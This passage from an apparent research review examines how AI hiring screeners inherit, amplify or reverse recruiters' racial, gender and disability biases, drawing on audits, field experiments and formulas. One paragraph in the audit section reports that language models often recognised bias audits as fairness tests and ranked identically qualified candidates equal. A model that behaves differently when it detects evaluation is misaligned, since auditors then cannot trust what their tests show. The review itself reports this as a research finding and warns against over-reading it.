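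| What the model sees | Rule | A advanced | B advanced | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | Sampling | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| The group | Majority | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Only the club | Sampling | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.9 |
| Only the club | Majority | 90% | 50% | 40 |

With sampling, hiding the group removes about four fifths of the gap, but it also moves some of the harm to applicants from A who mention the club. Their chance falls from 60% to 47.5%, while the chance for applicants from B who don't mention it rises from 45% to 54.6%.

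The size of the remaining gap follows a simple formula, provided that the recruiters reacted only to the group:

$$\text{gap after hiding} = r^2 \times \text{gap before}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the group. In the example, $r^2$ is 0.19, and 0.19 × 15 gives the 2.9 points. When an application contains many proxies, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that they jointly explain. A single sports club is weak evidence of group membership, but a full résumé also lists schools, addresses, languages, hobbies and dates. If these features together explained 80% of the variation, 12 of the 15 points would remain.

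Under the majority rule, hiding the group from the model leaves a gap of 40 percentage points, well over twice the recruiters' own. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the recruiters' rates. If they had advanced five percentage points more of each group, both learned rates would exceed 50% and the model would advance everyone.

*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a screening program of this kind, which St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to choose applicants for interview. A staff member wrote it to save work, and the school also hoped it would end inconsistencies between selectors. By 1979, after repeated adjustments, its scores correlated 90 to 95% with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form didn't ask about race,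 so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and members of racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record.

The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. *St. George's Medical School* (1988), in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, reports that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) presents the case as a system that learned from biased training data, while the editorial says a person studied the panel's choices and wrote the rules by hand. Either way, the system closely copied the panel and had the same bias, but was more consistent. Unlike in the sports club example, somebody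 at St George's put the proxy in deliberately, whereas a trained model can pick one up without anyone intending it.

### A random recruiter from the past

The 45% rate for group B could mean that every recruiter was mildly biased. It could also arise if three quarters of the recruiters advanced 60% of both groups, while the remaining quarter advanced 60% of group A but rejected everyone in group B, since 0.75 × 60% = 45%. A model trained only on the pooled decisions can't distinguish these cases.

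Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse what a model learns from such a mixture. If $k$ experts label the data, each equally often, a perfectly fitted model gives answer $y$ to case $x$ with probability

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

where $f_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives that answer. This is what would happen if the employer handed each application to a randomly chosen past recruiter. With the sampling rule, a quarter of B's applicants in effect meet a recruiter who would reject them whatever they had written. Dismissing those recruiters doesn't help, because their old decisions stay in the record. Recruiters who handled more applications count for more. And since discrimination is concentrated in a minority of companies, a vendor that pools the records of many employers can carry those companies' decisions to applicants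 elsewhere.

A sampling-rule screener also can't choose better, on average, than the best of the recruiters it copies, because its expected performance is the average of theirs.

The majority rule can do better, because it outvotes individual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on the written moves of online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, so they nearly always chose the most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player but leaves the ones most players share.

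Whether majority voting removes the effect of the discriminating quarter of recruiters depends on how strongly the others agree. In the example, the fair recruiters advance only 60% of both groups, so the discriminating recruiters' rejections bring B's rate down to 45%, and the majority rule rejects all of B. If the fair recruiters had advanced 80% of both groups, B's rate would be 60%, and the majority rule would advance all of B.

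### Amplification outside hiring

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how noise affects amplification. They briefly showed 50 people pictures of 12 faces each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the pictures were sad on average, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new pictures as sad.

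To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the network again on two artificial sets of labels, each with the same 3-point tilt towards "sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When they were otherwise random, the network called every picture sad, because the pictures didn't help it predict the label and its best guess was always the slightly more common one. Judging faces for half a second differs greatly from reading résumés, but the recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study agreed so little that hiring records may well be noisy enough for the same thing to happen.

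A model can amplify in this way even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any method that assigns each person the most likely label, unless the model can identify every label with certainty. The paper also examines a commercial database that predicts the race of US voters. In North Carolina, the database's labels undercounted African-American voters by 28.2% compared with voters' self-reported race. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and picking the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9.

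Drawing labels at random avoids that second error but gets more individuals wrong. Dong and colleagues propose labelling everybody jointly, choosing the most likely set of labels whose totals match the probabilities. This loses almost no accuracy in their data. A screener could use the same method to advance the highest-ranked 60% of A and 45% of B. It would give consistent answers and match the recruiters' rates without random draws, but it would also keep their 15-point bias exactly.

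The forced choice may not be the only thing that amplifies bias in language models. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed more bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. The difference remained when the model gave ratings on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two options.

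### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Long before machine learning was used in hiring, psychologists found that removing noise from expert judgments could improve predictions. They fitted a simple weighted sum to an expert's past judgments, then used the sum in place of the expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews the results. In a study by Goldberg (1970), 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of them, the model of the psychologist predicted the later diagnosis better than the psychologist had. In Dawes's own study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students, compared with 0.25 for a model of the committee.

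The reason is easiest to see if one splits each judgment into the part the model reproduces and the part it misses. Then

$$r_J = R\, r_M + \sqrt{1-R^2}\; r_E$$

where $r_J$ and $r_M$ are the correlations of the judge and the model with the true outcome, $R$ is the correlation between judge and model, and $r_E$ is the correlation between the outcome and the judge's departures from the model. If those departures are pure noise, $r_E$ is zero, and a judge who has a correlation of 0.8 with the model predicts only 80% as well as the model does. The judge comes out ahead only if the departures contain enough real insight. With $R$ at 0.8, they would have to predict the outcome more than a third as well as the model does.

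If the judge also takes the same number of points off every application from group B, a model with group membership as an input reproduces the deduction in full, because it is part of the judge's stable policy. The deduction pushes B's applicants further down the model's ranking than the judge's, because scores without the noise are less spread out. With $R$ at 0.8, a deduction worth 0.4 standard deviations of the judge's scores is worth 0.5 standard deviations of the model's. A model can therefore predict better than the recruiter it copies while treating one group worse than the recruiter did.

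Dawes also found reason to doubt that the judge's policy was worth copying. Formulas that gave each factor a random weight, but counted it correctly as good or bad, did about as well on average as the models of the judges. In the admissions study, these formulas reached a correlation of 0.39, and adding up test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college, each on a common scale, reached 0.48. The comparison with the committee rests on only 23 students, but equal weights also beat the models of the judges in the other four studies Dawes lists. The experts knew which factors mattered, but their weighting added little, and in hiring the weighting can contain the bias. An employer could get the consistency of a formula without fitting it to recruiters' decisions.

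### When noise helps a model unlearn bias

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that noise in recruiters' decisions can help as well as harm, because an inconsistent recruiter sometimes gives a chance to people whom a consistent one would always reject.

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter with one interview to offer must choose between two types of candidate. The better type passes the interview with probability $p_1$ and the weaker type with the lower probability $p_0$. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but moods and other accidents sometimes tip the choice, so the better type gets the interview with probability $q$, which is at most one half. An engineer then trains an algorithm on data that contain a 1 for each candidate who was interviewed and passed, and a 0 for everyone else, including those who never got an interview. The algorithm estimates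 a success rate of $q\,p_1$ for the better type and $(1-q)\,p_0$ for the weaker one, and always picks the type with the higher estimate. It therefore picks the better type if

$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0$$

Suppose the better type passes 60% of the time and the weaker type 30%. If the recruiter chooses the better type 40% of the time, the estimates are 0.24 and 0.18, and the algorithm always chooses the better type. If the recruiter chooses the better type only 25% of the time, the estimates are 0.15 and 0.225, and the algorithm never chooses it, which is worse than the recruiter. With no noise, the algorithm copies the recruiter's mistake exactly.

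In this example, the algorithm corrects the recruiter's bias only if $q$ is above 1/3. If the weaker type passed 50% of the time, the recruiter would have to choose the better type more than 45% of the time. The bias is therefore easier to correct when the gap between the types is large. Even when the algorithm chooses correctly, it underestimates the better type's advantage. At $q$ = 0.4, it estimates that the better type is a third more successful, when it is actually twice as successful.

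For equally good candidates, the turning point is one half, and a biased recruiter is always below it. Noise therefore can't help group B as a whole in the example at the start of this section. Its members are as good as A's, but their lower interview rate makes them look less successful, so the algorithm always prefers A. Noise can still help a strong applicant from B whom recruiters passed over for a weaker one from A. There will be many such pairs where qualifications vary, so the benefit may be considerable, but it falls short of equal treatment.

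### Decision or outcome?

Cowgill's result also depends on what the algorithm predicts. If the data recorded only whom the recruiter chose, the algorithm would compare $q$ with $1-q$. It would rank the better type lower whenever $q$ was below one half, however noisy the recruiter was. Only the interview results provide evidence that the recruiter was wrong.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) compares three possible labels, and the 60/45 example can illustrate all of them. Suppose the applicants look identical on paper, but recruiters can judge each one's chance of success from something outside the data, such as a phone call. In both groups, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The recruiters advance members of A whose chance is at least 40% and members of B whose chance is at least 55%, so 60% of A and 45% of B advance.

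| What the model predicts | Applicants it learns from | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter advanced the applicant | All | 60% | 45% |
| The recruiter advanced the applicant, who then succeeded | All | 42% | 35% |
| The applicant succeeded | Only those advanced | 70% | 77.5% |

A model trained on either of the first two labels favours A. One trained on the third favours B, because the members of B who got through had to meet a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The more the recruiters discriminate against B, the more this model overrates B. The reversal requires the recruiters to have relevant information that the model lacks. If they chose randomly among identical résumés, the candidates they advanced would be no better than the rest, and the third label would correctly give 50% for both groups. Rambachan and Roth also assume that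 success is measured without bias, which may not hold if the same recruiters write the performance reviews.

Reversal also leads to mistakes, because the model then overrates B. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the first and third labels from the firm's point of view. It finds that reversal serves the firm better than copying the decisions until human prejudice passes some level, after which copying is better. This is probably because only exceptional members of B get through under extreme prejudice, and the firm learns very little from them about the others.

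Cowgill's label is the second one. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained on this label inherits bias, in the sense that it treats B worse as the recruiters become more biased. Such a model can still reduce bias in Cowgill's sense, by treating B better than the recruiters did. An employer deciding whether to replace its recruiters needs Cowgill's comparison of the model with the recruiters.

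### Cowgill's field experiment

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a screening algorithm at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on four years of applications, generally without names or demographic data, to predict who would receive a job offer. Applicants whom recruiters had screened out counted as not receiving one. Because the algorithm was trained on offers rather than on the screening decisions themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how a screener that copies human "advance" and "reject" decisions would perform. Offers also depended partly on human judgment, because interviewers decided who passed. Cowgill shows that if interviewers mark one group down severely enough, no amount of noise in the screening will let the algorithm correct that bias.

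Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, were automatically offered an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment. Recruiters interviewed about half of the candidates they screened. In the automatic group, about 80% were interviewed and the rest withdrew. The two groups were treated differently only in the case of candidates whom the algorithm selected but recruiters would have rejected, so comparing the groups shows how those candidates performed.

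Of these candidates, 37% passed the interviews. Cowgill reports that the group was 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had picked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured mainly by lines of code added and deleted. The gains came mostly from non-traditional candidates, such as people without referrals, prior experience or a degree from an elite college. The algorithm led the company to hire more women and members of racial minorities.

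This is good evidence that an algorithm trained on biased screening can outperform the screeners. The evidence for the theory about noise is weaker. Cowgill says the effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the 2020 paper is an unfinished draft, and its section on the role of noise is still empty. The experiment also took place at a company that wanted to hire every qualified engineer it could find, so a firm with few places and many applicants might see different results. Still, the contrast with Li and colleagues' imitation model, whose scores were almost unrelated to who was eventually hired, is suggestive.

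The experiment also gives reason to doubt records made after a screener is introduced. Recruiters who judged the algorithm's picks without knowing its choices agreed with it on 60% of those who hadn't withdrawn. When Cowgill's company told them the algorithm's choice first, they agreed on 85%. In Glickman and Sharot's study, people who saw the biased network's answers gradually adopted its bias, even when they judged a picture before seeing the network's answer for it. They called 49.9% of the pictures sad before seeing any of its answers, and 61% by the last round. An employer that retrains its screener on decisions made with the screener's help may be copying the screener's earlier output, with less human noise and perhaps more bias.

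### A perfect match overall

An employer could miss all of these effects if it checked only whether the model's overall advance rate matched the recruiters'. In the 60/45 example, the recruiters advanced 52.5% of all applicants. A model that copies their bias by advancing 60% of A and 45% of B matches that rate, as does an unbiased model that advances 52.5% of each group and a model that reverses the bias by advancing 45% of A and 60% of B. The total variation distance from the recruiters' overall decisions is zero in all three cases.

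The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so a rate that is too high for one group can offset one that is too low for another. The arithmetic is the same in Wu and Bodhwani's example of swapped rates, which uses groups of judges instead of groups of applicants.

Measuring the match separately for each group reveals the swap. In the third case, the distance is 0.15 for both A and B. The employer also needs to know the direction of each error, which the distance doesn't show, and it needs a large enough sample. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 14 points either way, so even a 15-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. To detect a gap of two points, about the size that Kline and colleagues found between Black and white applicants, an employer with these advance rates would need nearly 5,000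 applicants in each group. Checking combinations of race, sex and age requires even more applicants, because each additional division leaves fewer in every group.

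## Do current AI models screen the way human recruiters do?

In 2018, Amazon reported that an internal hiring tool had discriminated against female applicants (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*). The company abandoned the tool, and the case did much to spread the expectation that AI screeners inherit human bias.

Some early tests of language models fitted that expectation. Wilson and colleagues reran three models that had shown racial bias in a 2024 audit. These models turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then rank résumés by how similar their numbers are to the job description's. When white and Black candidates competed, white candidates took about 83% of the places in the top tenth. But the early evidence was mixed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists three audits from 2024 that found penalties for minority applicants,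 and two from 2023 and 2024 that found favouritism towards women and minorities. Tests of newer models mostly find either a tilt towards Black and female applicants or no measurable tilt.

### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared 29 language models with human employers, using occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidate profiles from public labour statistics. They made eight résumés from each profile, identical except for a block stating the candidate's gender and race (Black or white) and whether the candidate reported a disability. A model then read the job requirements and two résumés from different profiles, and had to choose one by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

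The two candidates always differed in qualifications, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects:

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{P_j} = \sum_g b_g\,(m_{gi} - m_{gj}) + \sum_k w_k\,(q_{ki} - q_{kj}) + c\,o_{ij}$$

$P_i$ and $P_j$ are the chances that the model picks candidate $i$ or candidate $j$. $m_{gi}$ is 1 if candidate $i$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, $q_{ki}$ is the candidate's level of qualification $k$ (education, experience, grades or skills), and $o_{ij}$ indicates which résumé came first. The regression estimates the weights $b_g$, $w_k$ and $c$. When a member of group $g$ is compared with an equally qualified non-member, the model picks the member $e^{b_g}$ times as often as the non-member, so membership has no effect if $b_g$ is zero.

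Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human preferences. The table compares their average to a pooled analysis of 169 correspondence experiments with human employers from 2005 to 2020.

| Applicants | Positive decisions from human employers | Positive decisions from instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | −32% | +9% |
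| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −41% | −6% |
| Women, compared with men | +4% | +13% |

The models' preferences are smaller than they look from the percentages. Between two equally qualified candidates, a 9% advantage for the Black candidate means that candidate is chosen about 52 times in 100. Being female has roughly the same effect as an extra year of education. Still, every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Disability helped candidates with some models and hurt them with others.

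The models also weighted the same qualifications differently by group. Better general skills helped Black, female and disabled candidates more than others. When a résumé listed no work experience, the chances of female and disabled candidates fell further than those of other candidates. The pattern resembles statistical discrimination by human employers. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate.

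The estimates in the human column are less certain than they look, especially for race. Lippens's more recent meta-analysis puts the penalty for Black applicants at 17% after correcting for publication bias, and Kline and colleagues found a penalty of 8% at the 108 large US companies they tested. The human and model columns also come from different tasks. Employers usually inferred race from a name and could call back as many applicants as they liked, whereas the models were told each applicant's race explicitly and had to pick one of two.

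### Before and after post-training

A language model first learns to predict ordinary text. Its developers then post-train it to produce an instruction-tuned model. Wang and colleagues used ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, which let them estimate its effect separately from that of the model's design.

The advantage for women rose from about 3% before post-training to about 13% afterwards, and the advantage for Black candidates rose from about 2% to about 10%. The penalty for disabled candidates also grew, from about 3% to about 8%. Wang and colleagues describe this as an amplification of 396% for women, 413% for Black candidates and 152% for disabled candidates.

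These percentages are easy to misread because, before post-training, the models barely responded to the résumés and chose almost at random. Post-training multiplied the weight they gave to qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, and the weight they gave to gender and race by about 5. Much of the amplification therefore comes from the models starting to respond to the résumés at all. The penalty for disability grew only 2.5-fold, so it shrank relative to every qualification in the study. It fell from the equivalent of about 1.6 years of education to about 0.9 years.

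To explain why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. Of 110,295 safety-related examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples advocating equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. These differences could plausibly explain the result, but the evidence is a correlation across three groups in one model family. Changing the data and retraining the model would test this properly.

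Post-training may also introduce an age bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job vacancy and two candidates to choose between, and compared each model's choices before and after post-training. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back candidates over 45, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In the Olmo models, the shift arose when the developers trained them on example answers, the step that also most improved their use of qualifications.

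Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. The share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues think most of the agreement reflects skills and college subjects, which an employer would want a screener to notice. But when models agree, a rejected applicant has fewer chances elsewhere than with human employers, whose biases vary more from company to company.

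### Which generations reversed direction?

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in June 2026 using Kline, Rose and Walters's method. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications, one application at a time. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white.

The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models were tested.

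The pattern for gender is similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with results, ten favoured women and two showed no gap. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's separate test of 22 models and 70 professions, which also found a preference for women in nearly all of them.

OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white names, its 2024 model (GPT-4o-mini) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model (GPT-5.4-mini) showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods. That would fit these results, but the evidence for a reversal includes only one model from 2023, and the three OpenAI models differ in size as well as age. There is much stronger evidence, from 13 models by eight developers, that models from 2024 onwards don't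 reproduce the average human racial gap.

Names also changed few decisions. In 94% of pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer.

### Why the audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran got a different result in September 2026. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error included zero.

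The 9% advantage that Wang and colleagues measured would produce a gap of about two points among borderline applicants, but the range that Vohra and Ravikiran consider plausible extends only to half a point. Lower precision alone doesn't explain this conflict, which probably has several causes.

One difference between the studies is how they indicated the applicant's race. Wang and colleagues stated it outright, while Gao and colleagues used names, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier work in which models responded more favorably to an explicit label than to indirect signs of the same group. An employer's screener is more likely to receive a name than a label, so the audits that used names are closer to real hiring.

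The choice of applications also matters, because a name can change a decision only when the applicant is close to the cutoff. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles for each field, and few of the hiring profiles may have been borderline. Gao and colleagues drew on about 6,000 job postings and could detect gaps of less than half a point. They also tested a wider range of models, including several small ones, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, had the largest racial gap.

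The wording of the job advertisement can also affect how a model screens candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some open models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led to penalties for them. Two audits of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different advertisements.

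Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one profile under four names, one for each race, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the profiles also differed in quality, this fell to 2%. The equal rankings make the most obvious kind of audit, which changes only the name, uninformative. They don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, since the models also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby.

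The order of the résumés can matter as much as race. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a résumé by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found two models with the opposite bias, which chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first.

The size of the tilt therefore varies by model and by how an employer uses it. Together, these audits support at most the claim that recent models rarely show the average human penalty for Black names, and that any tilt in favour of Black names is usually small.

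### Running the same screen twice

A screener also needs to give the same CV the same result each time. In November 2026, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues tested this in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* with two GPT models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two decision models, JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. All four scored 572 real CVs for 11 jobs on the same seven criteria, and the researchers ran the whole screen seven times without changing anything.

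The reference shortlist for each job consisted of the five candidates with the highest average score. On average, 18.3% of them were missing from the top five in each run with GPT-6.1 Sol, 29.6% with GPT-6 Luna, 2.9% with JEV and none with Laya. An applicant who belonged on the shortlist would thus miss the top five in roughly one run out of five with GPT-6.1 Sol and one out of three with GPT-6 Luna.

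The GPT models were much more consistent when they only had to separate suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Sol departed from its usual verdict in 1.7% of cases and Luna in 5.6%. Shortlists vary more because many candidates have nearly the same score, and both models often produced ties at the cutoff. If the only options were "advance" and "reject", most of this variation would affect borderline applicants, as it seems to with human recruiters.

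The models' answers vary between these runs because their reasoning mode accepts only the default temperature, so the employer can't turn the randomness down. This instability is separate from the sampling rule because it isn't linked to disagreement among recruiters.

Noise on this scale also makes bias hard to detect. Ul Haq and colleagues added a line to each CV giving a gender, an ethnicity, a region of origin or a name, and neither GPT model's scores changed significantly. Adding such a line pushed between 3.7% and 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five off the shortlist, a smaller share than rerunning the model did. JEV's scores were steady enough to reveal very small effects. It scored CVs that stated Black ethnicity 0.20 points out of 100 higher than those that stated white ethnicity, and CVs with Asian names 0.11 points lower than those with white names. The GPT models could have a bias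 of that size without it showing up.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones, though. Laya gave identical answers every time but was barely better than chance at telling suitable from unsuitable candidates. The other three were only moderately good. Given one suitable and one unsuitable candidate, they scored the suitable one higher about 64% of the time.

### People and software judging the same candidates

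All the comparisons so far set models against employers who judged different applications. A better test would have both judge the same ones. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They have tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project, but have not yet run the test with humans. Two studies of real recruitment platforms come closer to a direct comparison.

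For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and had both recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool's developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it models human judgment, though not that of these recruiters. It uses only the transcript.

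The AI agreed with the recruiters much less than they agreed with one another. The correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.43, compared with 0.66 between recruiters where four of them scored the same interviews. Men made up 59% of the candidates, 63% of the recruiters' shortlist (their top tenth) and 42% of the AI's. Candidates from underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 32% of the candidates, 30% of the recruiters' shortlist and 42% of the AI's.

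These figures don't show which shortlist was fairer, because the quality of the candidates' answers may have differed between groups. For outside evidence, Avery and colleagues looked for the candidates on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. A candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When both scores were included in the same analysis, the difference was 6.8 points for the AI score and only 0.9 for the recruiters' score.

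This is encouraging evidence for the AI tool, but the two scores together explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job also depends on other employers' decisions, and many large companies use the same platform. If the same AI tool screened some of these candidates elsewhere, its scores may partly have predicted its own decisions.

The recruiters' scores were noisy in familiar ways. They drifted over the day and predicted new jobs less well in later hours. Recruiters' scores for the first answer also correlated with their scores for later answers at more than 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. The recruiters may have stuck with an early impression, though some correlation is expected because a good candidate should do well on several questions.

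The software did worse on gender balance at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters looked for candidates in a database of CVs. The recruiters could start from a list recommended by an algorithm or search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance as the rate at which women were chosen divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

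| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| Their picks from the list itself | 0.79 |
| Their own searches after seeing the list | 0.88 |

The combination of recruiter and algorithm came closest to equal rates for women and men. However, recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. The ratios also compare all women with all men in the database, including people in different occupations, so they don't measure bias between equally qualified candidates.

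The two tools learned from different data, which may be why one favoured women and the other didn't. The American tool learned from expert ratings of interview answers. Jobindex trained its algorithm on the responses of candidates whom recruiters had already contacted, so the data included no one they had passed over. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm picked up a bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photographs.

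### What a match to the human average would change

If an employer tuned one of the instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested to match the average human record, the model's 9% advantage for Black applicants would become a penalty. The penalty would be 32% by the benchmark in their comparison, or 17% by Lippens's corrected figure. Either would be a larger departure from equal treatment than the original advantage.

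If the target is the 108 companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment, matching would reverse the direction of the bias without changing its size much, because the companies' penalty of 8% is about the same size as the models' advantage. But in Gao and colleagues' audit, which used the same method as that experiment, only one of the 13 newer models had a racial gap larger than the companies' 2.1 points, so matching would still move most of those models further from equal treatment. If Vohra and Ravikiran are right about the latest models, matching would introduce a bias where there was almost none.

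Matching the models to human decisions would be even worse for disabled applicants, because human employers penalise them far more than the models already do. It would bring the treatment of men and women closer to equal, by reducing the models' 13% advantage for women to the 4% that employers give on average.

These are averages, and an employer would tune a model to its own hiring record. If a company's recruiters treat Black and white names alike, matching the model to their decisions would reduce its racial bias. At a company that strongly favours men, the same process could turn the model's advantage for women into a penalty. Recruiters tend to err in the opposite direction from the model on race, but that does not excuse the model's bias, because it does not help an applicant who loses a place because of race.

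### When recruiters see the AI's advice

All this assumes that the record contains human decisions. Once recruiters work with an AI screener, it contains something else.

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Since participants had to pick three, they normally had to pick more people from one group than the other.

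Participants received no advice in the first round. In later rounds they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI, which the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. For well-paid jobs, participants without advice favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. This figure rose to 90% when the advice recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With moderately biased advice, participants favoured each group about as often as the advice did.

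Even participants who considered the advice poor shifted their choices a long way towards it when it favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far professionals would follow biased advice. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nobody's job was at stake. The four candidates were equally good, so following the advice was also a reasonable way to break the tie. But Cowgill found the same tendency among recruiters at a real company.

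A little arithmetic shows what this does to a record. If recruiters follow the advice in a share $s$ of cases and otherwise judge for themselves, the gap between two groups in the record is

$$\text{gap in record} = s \times \text{AI's gap} + (1-s) \times \text{recruiters' gap}$$

In Cowgill's experiment, knowing the algorithm's choices raised the recruiters' agreement with it from 60% to 85%. This implies that $s$ is about 0.63, because 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.60 is roughly 0.85. Suppose the recruiters would favour white applicants by 2.1 points on their own, and the AI favours Black applicants by 1 point. The record would then favour white applicants by less than 0.2 points, and an employer who used it to estimate the recruiters' own bias would miss nearly all of that bias.

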